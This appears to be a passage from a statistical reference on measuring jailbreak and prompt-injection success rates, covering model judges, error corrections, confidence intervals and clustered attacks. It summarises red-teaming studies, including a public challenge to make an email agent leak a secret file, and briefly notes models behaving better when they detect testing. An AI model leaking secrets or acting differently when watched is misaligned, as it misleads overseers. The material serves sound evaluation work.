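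The study is good evidence that judges can change the apparent ranking of attacks, but the 52.7% for persuasion needs more caution. Qwen3 30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and scored the replies, and nobody had checked its accuracy for this task. The researchers also didn't repeat the complete experiment.

### Judges that agree but miss the successes

A judge can agree closely with a more accurate one but be useless for measuring how often attacks still succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that labels every attack a failure is right 99% of the time.

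In Bin Safi's study, eight model judges applied the same rubric to the same 900 replies, and their compliance rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama 3.1 8B classed no replies as compliant, while Claude Opus 5 classed 179 as compliant. Llama still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78.0% of replies, because both classed most of them as refusals. A judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed on 71.6%.

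The smaller judges mostly labeled the successes they missed as evasions. The rubric gave fiction and educational overviews as examples of evasion, and many of the attacks had produced harmful answers in those forms. Bin Safi suggests that the smaller judges responded to the form rather than the content, which is plausible but untested. The judges had to answer with a single label, and the study didn't test safety classifiers or judges that explain their reasoning first.

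Publishing how often a judge used each label takes little extra work and can expose this problem. If a judge labels 180 replies evasive and none compliant, someone should read the evasive ones. People in Bin Safi's study classed about 27% of one set and 28% of the other as compliant, well above the reference judge's figures, although the samples were small.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows the opposite problem, in which a judge counts harmless replies as successes. The researchers attacked four open models, kept 6,642 replies that one trained judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label them. The labelers found only 1,437 of them, or about 22%, harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Because the study kept only flagged replies, it left out the easy refusals that make up most of a test. The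 results therefore show that judges struggle with convincing false alarms, but they don't show that judges guess at random on ordinary replies.

### The AI4I panel

Using several judges reduces the influence of any single one. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used a four-out-of-five panel, with judges from five vendors, to review 6,840 attempts that a faster scorer had flagged.

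The judges confirmed widely varying shares of the flagged attempts: GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. Because Gemini so rarely voted for success, four votes usually came from the other four judges. Requiring all five votes made the result depend largely on Gemini.

Franco kept every vote and published the results under each rule, with tree search and persuasion combined:

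| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (used in the study) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of the other two models depends on the threshold. Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, and stronger if the rule requires three or more. The absolute rates are even less certain, since the rate for Opus 4.8 falls by a factor of more than seven between the first row and the last. Testers should choose the rule before seeing the results and also publish the rates under the other rules, as Franco did.

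Votes alone can't show which threshold is right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges consistently disagreed with people on some kinds of request even when they were nearly unanimous. Those were older safety judges, so Franco's panel may do better, but models from five vendors may still make correlated mistakes.

### Successes the panel never sees

Franco's count omits any success that the first scorer missed, whatever voting rule the panel uses. If the scorer catches 80% of successes and the panel confirms 90% of those, the two stages together catch 72%. Lowering the panel's threshold to one vote could raise that figure to 80% at most.

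Missed successes matter most when few attacks appear to work. Based on the published percentages for the persuasion test on Fable 5, the scorer flagged about 61 replies, and the panel confirmed 33 of them. The panel did not review the other 4,700 or so non-empty replies. If 1% of those were harmful, the study missed 47 successes, more than the 33 it counted.

The panel confirmed 93.8% of the tree-search attempts that the scorer flagged on Fable 5.1, but the tester can infer little from this rate about how many successes the scorer missed. A scorer that flagged only the most blatant successes would get an equally high rate while missing many others. To estimate the number of missed successes, the tester also has to send the panel a random sample of unflagged replies.

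### Reading the whole reply

Some replies begin with a refusal and then give the attacker what they asked for. When Franco read a sample of unanimously confirmed replies from the persuasion test on Fable 5.1, about a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco argues that these are real successes because the attacker still gets the content.

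A reply that opens with a refusal can also go on to be harmless. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that process audio, people labelled 500 replies without knowing which model or defence had produced them. By their labels, the study's model judge had wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless replies as harmful and missed three of the 186 harmful ones. All 43 wrongly flagged replies began with a clear refusal and continued with related but safe material, such as advice on prevention.

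A judge that sees only the first few lines of a reply can't tell a complete refusal from a refusal followed by compliance. Cutting long replies to save money can therefore make the judge miss successful attacks. Showing the whole reply doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, so the rubric should also tell the judge to check whether the text after the refusal would help someone carry out the original request.

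### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The observed success rate is $\text{TPR}\times\text{true rate} + \text{FPR}\times(1-\text{true rate})$, where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags and FPR is the share of failures that it flags. Suppose 0.5% of 10,000 attempts succeed, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 1%. The judge flags 45 of the 50 successes and about 100 of the 9,950 failures. The observed rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are actually failures.

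A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} = \frac{1.445\%-1\%}{90\%-1\%} = 0.5\%.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for diagnostic tests in 1978. It assumes that the TPR is higher than the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the two are close, the denominator is small and the result is unstable, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes.

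In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates from replies that people have labelled. Say the readers label 300 failed attempts and find that the judge wrongly flagged three. The best estimate of the FPR is 1%, but a 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With the observed rate and the TPR unchanged, the corrected success rate depends heavily on where the FPR lies:

| FPR | Corrected success rate |
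|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 2.9% | Below zero |

The last row is impossible, because a judge with that FPR would have flagged far more than 1.4% of the replies. Even after ruling that row out, the tester can't distinguish a system that almost never fails from one that fails 1.4% of the time. Uncertainty about the TPR matters much less here, because raising the TPR from 80% to 100% only lowers the corrected rate from 0.56% to 0.45%.

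Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Let $p$ be the observed rate in $n$ attempts and $\alpha$ the corrected rate, with $m_0$ failures and $m_1$ successes labelled by people. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\alpha^2\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

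With 10,000 attempts, 300 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the false positive rate term accounts for about 96% of the variance in the example. Running more attacks would shrink only the first term, so the tester would do better to spend the money on more human labels.

### Planning the human check

Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, with perhaps ten successes and ten failures, then calculating how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups. In their example, the variance formula gives an optimal ratio of about 66 labelled failures to every labelled success, so an even split would waste much of the labellers' time.

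When the judge flags only a few replies, people can read all of them. In the example, they would read 145 replies and should find the 45 real successes. There is then no need to estimate the FPR for that test, because the readers have found the false alarms directly.

The readers also need to check a random sample of unflagged replies for missed successes. If they read 500 and find none, up to about 0.6% of the unflagged replies could still be harmful. That would be 59 missed successes among the 9,855 unflagged replies, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.45% to about 1.0%. A reasonable minimum is therefore to read every flagged reply, or a few hundred chosen at random if there are too many, plus at least 500 unflagged ones. A tester who wants to claim a rate well below 1% will need to read more. Lowering the upper limit on misses to 0.1% would take about 3,000 unflagged replies with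 no successes among them.

Random sampling can be more efficient if the tester first divides the unflagged replies into groups. Software can set aside empty replies, and a second, more lenient judge can pick out suspicious ones. Readers can then check all the suspicious replies and a random sample of the rest. The tester has to record the chance of selection in each group and weight the results accordingly, because pooling the labels would overrepresent the suspicious replies. The sample should also cover every attack family, language and kind of harm in the test.

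Readers should see the original request and the full reply, but not the name of the model, the defence or the judge's verdict. Two people should label some of the replies independently, because human labels contain errors too. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of readers agreed on 85.0% of 40 replies in one set and 78.9% of 38 in the other. A second reader should check every apparent success in the unflagged sample. Each success in a sample of 500 represents about 20 across the 9,855 unflagged replies, so one reply wrongly labelled a success could add 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate.

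A judge's error rates, estimated from labels in one test, may not hold in another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing them for another model assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models, and Chouldechova and colleagues show that this assumption can be false. The tester should label a new sample whenever the target model, the attacks or the judge changes.

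## Putting an interval on the rate

The measured success rate would be uncertain even if the judge made no mistakes, because no test includes every possible attack. With a different sample of prompts, or different responses to the same prompts, the rate would have been somewhat higher or lower. An interval shows how much the rate could have varied by chance in this way.

### What a 95% interval claims

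*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The population has a true rate, and each draw gives a slightly different estimate of it. If a tester repeated the draw 1,000 times and calculated a 95% interval each time with a sound method, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Statisticians call this share the method's coverage.

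People often misread a 95% confidence interval as meaning that there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside that particular interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that this interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which also needs a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. With a few hundred trials and a prior that favours no rate, the two kinds of interval are usually similar, so the misreading does little harm.

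The assumption that attacks are drawn at random matters more. Testers usually write or collect their attacks, so the interval describes a hypothetical population of attacks like those in the test.

### Why the usual formula fails near zero

The interval most people learn first is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of trials. The square root is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The formula works well with thousands of independent trials and a rate far from 0% and 100%.

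The 95% Wald interval, which is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for well-defended systems because their rates are close to 0%. If no attack succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the test hasn't proved that every attack will fail. With one, two or three successes in 14 or more trials, the lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate.

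Suppose the true rate is 1% and a tester runs 100 independent attacks. About 37% of such tests produce no successes, and the interval then misses the true rate, so the formula's real coverage is about 63%. Bowyer and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall in simulations with 100 questions, where intervals meant to have 95% coverage had 92.5%. But their simulated rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so few were as low as the rates that matter here.

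### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson

The usual formula goes wrong because it takes the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead includes every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the result, using the standard error that the candidate rate would produce. With $z=1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

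The Clopper-Pearson interval does without standard errors and uses exact probabilities. If $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials and the tester observed $k$, the lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ are the rates at which

$$P(X\ge k \mid p_L)=2.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X\le k \mid p_U)=2.5\%.$$

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is a good example because it gives exact counts. Four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than the reference refusal, a rate of 1.22%.

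| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.03% | 2.41% |
| Wilson | 0.48% | 3.09% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.33% | 3.09% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible beforehand | 0.50% | 3.08% |

The usual formula puts both limits too low, which makes the system look safer than the evidence supports. The other three methods give almost the same upper limit, which is the one an operator is likely to care about.

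Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson tends to be wider than necessary, whereas Kaur recommends Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is, while Wilson comes close to 95% only on average. With 100 attacks and a true rate of 1%, for example, Wilson's coverage is 92% and Clopper-Pearson's is 98%. The guarantee is worth the extra width when someone will rely on the upper limit to approve a system, but Wilson is fine for a chart comparing dozens of rates.

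All of these intervals concern prompts, not individual responses. Even if the card gave the number of harmful responses, a tester could not treat the five responses to each prompt as independent trials. Kaur notes that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the flagged prompts.

### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successes has an especially simple upper limit. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that all $n$ independent attacks fail is $(1-p)^n$. The limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

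$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Result | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 129 browser scenarios | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0 of 520 prompts | 0.57% | 0.58% |

These limits are one-sided. The lower limit can only be zero, so the whole 5% risk of error goes on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% on that side, which raises the upper limits to 2.8% and 0.71%. Anyone publishing a limit should state whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

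The first row is the result for Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Each of the 129 scenarios had ten attempts, and all 1,290 failed. Calculating the limit from attempts instead of scenarios would give 0.23%, but only if the ten attempts in a scenario were independent. The 2.3% limit holds even if they weren't, because the share of attempts that succeed can't exceed the share of scenarios with at least one success.

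Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures in the same test. All three models faced the same 129 scenarios behind the same type of safeguards, so the second and third results add much less information than 258 new scenarios would. Pooling the models as 0 of 387 is therefore not justified, though it would give an upper limit of 0.77%.

### What a clean result can establish

Kaur uses the same arithmetic in reverse to find how often a flawed system would pass. Each figure in the table is the probability that a system with the given true rate produces no harmful output in a test of that size, which Kaur calls the probability of false certification.

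| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench has 520 prompts. A system that fails on 1% of such prompts would almost never get through all 520 without a failure, but one that fails on 0.1% would do so more often than not. To keep the chance of a pass with no failures below 5%, a test needs at least 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, so none reaches 2,995.

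The probability that a system with a clean result is unsafe also depends on what the tester believed beforehand, so the table doesn't give it. Kaur handles this by comparing two possible systems, one with twice the harm rate of the other. Suppose a tester thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. The same result barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, because the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%.

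How far the probability needs to fall depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates were equally likely at the start. Kaur calculates that a clean result would then need 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Running 92,097 prompts would be expensive for most testers, and Kaur argues that for very rare harms, the case for safety has to be based on other kinds of evidence.

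Kaur also argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether, because a clean result from 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure when the higher of the two rates being compared is 1%. The arithmetic is right, but both results count in the system's favour. A system with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is evidence for the lower rate. When the higher rate is 0.1%, one failure counts against the system and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

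The calculations assume independent trials and a single fixed scoring rule. The harm rates are also assumptions, because developers have published few estimates for frontier models. A stricter scoring rule raises the measured rate, so a test that was too small to detect a harm can become large enough. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, a clean result would be weaker evidence than the table implies.

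### Six thousand failed emails

A public challenge in 2026 shows how badly the rule of three can mislead when its assumptions fail. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes giving an agent an email address, posting it on a technology forum and inviting readers to make the agent reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of security instructions. It received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. Nobody got the secret, although 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts by June, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026).

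With $n=6{,}000$, the upper limit would be 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts, but the attempts were not independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if the idea behind them was bad, all 20 would fail. The agent also carried information from one attack to the next. After a few hundred, it began skipping emails that looked like injections, and around the 500th it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An agent with an ordinary inbox might receive one hostile email among hundreds of real ones, so it would not have had this warning.

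Counting people instead of emails gives a limit of 0.15%. This accounts for the 20 variations, but all 2,000 people were still attacking one agent with one set of instructions and one secret.

The participants were also mainly curious forum readers, not the attackers an operator would worry about most, and Irarrázaval says most of the attacks were one-shot attempts. The agent didn't reply to every email, because replies cost money, so attackers often got no feedback. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once, which fits the results of the adaptive tests described earlier.

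In Anthropic's own tests, a single attempt on Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface. The task and the attacks were different, but the gap is large enough that 0.05% should not be treated as a property of the model. Willison takes the challenge as a sign that developers' training has made injections much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. Both conclusions seem right. The challenge is decent evidence that casual attacks on this setup rarely work, but it provides little evidence about other attacks or setups.

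### Attacks that succeed or fail together

Most tests contain clusters, which are groups of trials that share a goal, template or scenario. In the invented test from the start of this reference, 12 of 500 attempts succeeded, and those 12 successes covered only six of the 100 goals. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.68 percentage points and an interval from 1.1% to 3.7%.

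Miller recommends averaging the attempts on each goal first, then calculating the standard error across the 100 averages. This gives 1.11 points and an interval from 0.2% to 4.6%. The rate is still 2.4%, but the interval is about 60% wider. (With successes on only six goals, even this is rough.)

The ratio of the two variances, which are the squares of the standard errors, is the design effect. Here it is about 2.6, so the 500 attempts contain as much information as roughly 190 independent ones. If every cluster has $m$ trials and the correlation between two trials in the same cluster is $\rho$, then

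$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0$ the trials are independent and the design effect is 1. At $\rho=1$ every trial in a cluster has the same outcome, so the design effect is $m$ and each cluster counts as a single trial. In the invented test, $m$ is 5 and $\rho$ is about 0.4.

More attempts per goal are therefore a poor substitute for more goals, because they average out the randomness in individual replies but not in which goals are on the list. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Making two attempts per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of attempts could cut it by more than two thirds.

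### The catalogue of 7,826 intents

Franco's fixed catalogue had six transformed prompts for each of 7,826 harmful intents, 46,956 in all, and 80 of them succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. The correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of prompts that share an intent depends on how those successes were distributed. It ranges from about 0, if each success fell on a different intent, to about 0.98, if they were packed into as few intents as possible. The published totals don't show the distribution, so any value of $\rho$ has to be an assumption.

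At a $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is $1+5\times0.3=2.5$, so the 46,956 prompts give about as much information as 18,800 independent ones. The table compares this with other values of $\rho$, two of which come from tests of ability rather than safety. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a $\rho$ of about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository and 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template.

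| Assumed $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | Approximate 95% interval for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 46,956 | 0.13% to 0.21% |
| 0.037 (shared repository) | 1.2 | 39,625 | 0.13% to 0.21% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 18,782 | 0.11% to 0.23% |
| 0.74 (shared template) | 4.7 | 9,991 | 0.09% to 0.25% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7,826 | 0.08% to 0.26% |

Even the worst case leaves the rate well below 0.3%, so clustering by intent does not threaten the study's main finding about these transformations.

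Larger clusters could matter more. The intents fall into 55 subcategories that average 854 prompts each. A correlation of 0.01 within subcategories would give a design effect of about 9.5 and reduce the catalogue to the equivalent of 4,900 independent prompts. The actual design effect would be higher, because the formula assumes clusters of equal size, and these vary widely. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which describes the same catalogue, explains that the sizes follow the distribution of documented harms and that nobody tried to balance them.

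For conclusions about fixed transformations in general, each of the six transformations is itself a cluster, and adding more intents does not increase the number of transformations.

### Resampling clusters or modelling them

A tester who has the full results can estimate the effect of clustering instead of assuming it. One way is to resample whole clusters: the tester draws goals at random with replacement, keeping all the attempts on each, until the sample has as many goals as the original test. The tester repeats this several thousand times, calculates the success rate for each sample, and takes the middle 95% of those rates as the interval. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that also accounts for clustering but doesn't require resampling. On three standard benchmarks, the clustered standard errors were between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones. *evalci*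 (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered intervals directly from tables of test results.

Resampling makes no assumption about how trials within a cluster are related, but it needs plenty of clusters. Qiu drew 100 maths problems from varying numbers of templates and checked how often supposed 95% intervals contained the true score:

| Templates × problems from each | Coverage, ignoring clusters | Coverage, resampling templates |
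|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

Resampling repositories gave 53% coverage when the coding tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one, because there were no others to draw. Resampling also fails completely when no attack succeeds, because every draw then has a rate of zero.

The beta-binomial model described earlier for repeated attempts can handle that case, with clusters taking the place of goals. The correlation within a cluster is $\rho = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. Suppose all 520 prompts in a test fail, but they come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The upper limit rises from 0.57% to 0.82%. Putting the effective sample size of 274 into the zero-success formula would give 1.1%, which is too high. Kaur warns against this shortcut because the design effect corrects a variance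 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ isn't a real count of trials.

A test with no successes contains no information about $\rho$, so the 0.1 must come from another source. Qiu found that earlier results can supply it. For single-attempt scores, multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests. For success within 16 attempts, coverage after the same correction was as low as 76%, so testers should be wary of using it for a rate within $k$ attempts. Qiu's maths results also come from a single small model, and nobody seems to have published a comparable check on attack data.

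A hierarchical model extends the beta-binomial by also treating the overall rate and the spread between clusters as unknown, each with its own prior. It can have several levels, such as prompts within intents within subcategories. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of this kind had the right coverage on small clustered tests. Coverage was too low with clustered standard errors and with methods that ignored the clusters.

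That comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the model and priors it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with mismatched priors, its coverage generally stayed at least as good as the usual formula's. But those simulations don't establish how it behaves with only a few successes in thousands of trials, where the prior on the spread can have a large influence.

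Resampling is the simpler choice when a test has at least 50 clusters and many of them contain successes. With few clusters or few successes, a statistical model is better, and the tester should show the interval for several plausible values of $\rho$ so that readers can see how much it depends on the assumed value.

### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Messages from an adaptive attacker are the most extreme kind of cluster. Each one depends on the replies to earlier ones, and all of them depend on the same person's skill or the same program's method. If the attacker has misunderstood the defence, a hundred failed messages may show only that one idea failed. The formula $(1-p)^n$ also doesn't apply, because it assumes a constant $p$ and the attacker is trying to raise $p$ with every message.

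The whole campaign therefore counts as one observation, which makes intervals very wide. After one failed campaign, the upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is 95%. That limit falls to 26% after ten failed campaigns and to 5% after 59. When four private companies found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, the upper limit on the chance that a fifth company of the same kind would find one was 53%, assuming the four worked independently.

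Four failed attempts by experts are more reassuring than they seem from the 53% upper bound, and Kaur's method of comparing two possible systems helps to explain why. If a red team would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the system is weak to a ninth of what they were. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor.

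A high success rate alone doesn't make a red team informative. If a team breaks weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 85% of the time, five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Kaur's percentages are only illustrations. To measure the rate against weak systems, a tester would have to send the team against a system known to be weak, and Kaur reports that developers almost never publish such a result. The rate against strong systems is harder to measure because it requires a system known to be strong.

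Franco used one attacking program to run a separate tree search on each of 7,826 intents. The 8.52% success rate on Opus 4.8 has an interval from 7.9% to 9.2%, ignoring any clustering by subcategory. This interval applies to that program on similar intents. It doesn't cover other attacking programs, because the study sampled only one.

### What the interval leaves out

A sampling interval accounts only for random sampling error. Several other sources of error can be much larger, and running more trials of the same kind doesn't reduce them.

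- The choice of attacks can move the rate by tens of points, as it did when Zhang and colleagues selected prompts from a single pool in different ways.
- The attacker's skill can matter even more. For the original Shade attacker's 2.68% success rate on Opus 5, counting the roughly 8,000 attempts as independent gives an interval of 2.3% to 3.1%. The stronger Shade's 90.93% on the same scenarios is far outside it.
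- Judge errors shift the whole interval, and correcting for them adds uncertainty that these formulas leave out.
- The system can change after the test, for example when an operator switches off a filter that annoys customers. Only a new test can show whether the rate has moved.

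## Comparing systems, versions and attacks

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if each is measured carefully. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A medical study would break the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Well-known papers on jailbreaks make the same kind of comparison.

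### One response against the best of 392

In a 2023 paper, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The established method, GCG, adds a computed string of characters to the request. They reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

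The Generation Exploitation test used 49 settings on each request and drew eight responses with each setting, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. The GCG test refined the adversarial string over 500 steps and then drew a single response. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore a rough estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single response does.

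With 392 tries, even a request that works only 1% of the time will almost certainly work at least once:

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 98\%.$$

These two figures can't show whether Generation Exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

When the experiment was repeated with more samples, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost every temperature setting, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature. A higher temperature made some requests less likely to work, but it gave others that had almost never worked a small chance, which is enough for an attacker with many tries.

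### The baseline for a new attack

A new attack should therefore have to succeed more often than resending the same request unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues tested resending on 160 requests from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreaks. They sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests with about 50 tries each, and most of the others stayed below 60%. A single unchanged request had worked 31% of the time.

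The 83% and 88% figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges. The main text also lists the model as the 7B, while an appendix lists it as the 13B. Models tend to produce more nonsense at such a high temperature, and a judge's false alarms add up over 50 tries. Some of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, which probably raised both figures.

Still, anyone presenting a new attack should run this baseline. They should send the plain requests to the same system as many times as the attack is allowed, and use the same judge. If the attack reaches 88% of goals and repetition alone reaches 83%, the attack adds five percentage points. They should run the baseline at the system's normal temperature as well as at a high one, since an outside attacker may not be able to change the temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N, which varies each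 request at random, as a harder baseline to beat.

### How a judge can create a difference

Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. The first two rows below show two hypothetical systems from Chouldechova and colleagues with the same true success rate. The error rates follow from their figures. The last two rows are an invented example with better defences.

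| System | True rate | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Judge's accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 1% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| D | 1% | 90% | 1.0% | 98.9% | 1.9% |

System D appears twice as easy to attack as system C, although the two are equally robust and the judge is right 98.9% of the time on each. Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives together, so the judge can be equally accurate on two systems while making a different mix of errors on each.

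A judge's error rate can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made on other models. The error rate can also depend on the attack. For example, a jailbreak that adds strings of nonsense may get rambling replies that a judge wrongly counts as successes. The correction for judge errors therefore needs separate error rates for each system and each attack.

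### Three Claude models on the same intents

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* meets many of these requirements. He ran tree search and persuasion attacks against all three models on the same 7,826 intents, a total of 15,652 attempts per model, and used the same panel of judges throughout.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, all attempts | 5.76% (902) | 2.72% (426) | 8.19% (1,282) |
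| Attempts that got an answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

In the first row, the newest model is the easiest to attack. Franco concludes that robustness doesn't always improve from one version to the next. But he tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, months after the others, so he is comparing pairs of target and attacker, not just targets.

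Franco gives three reasons why the new attacker is unlikely to explain the whole rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. One is that he expects a stronger attacker to help every kind of attack about equally, but says the gap was large for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among answered attempts. However, his table shows the tree search rate rising from 9.74% to 12.07%. His assumption that all attacks would benefit equally is also doubtful, because persuasion depends on one well-written prompt, while tree search gives a weaker writer several chances to recover.

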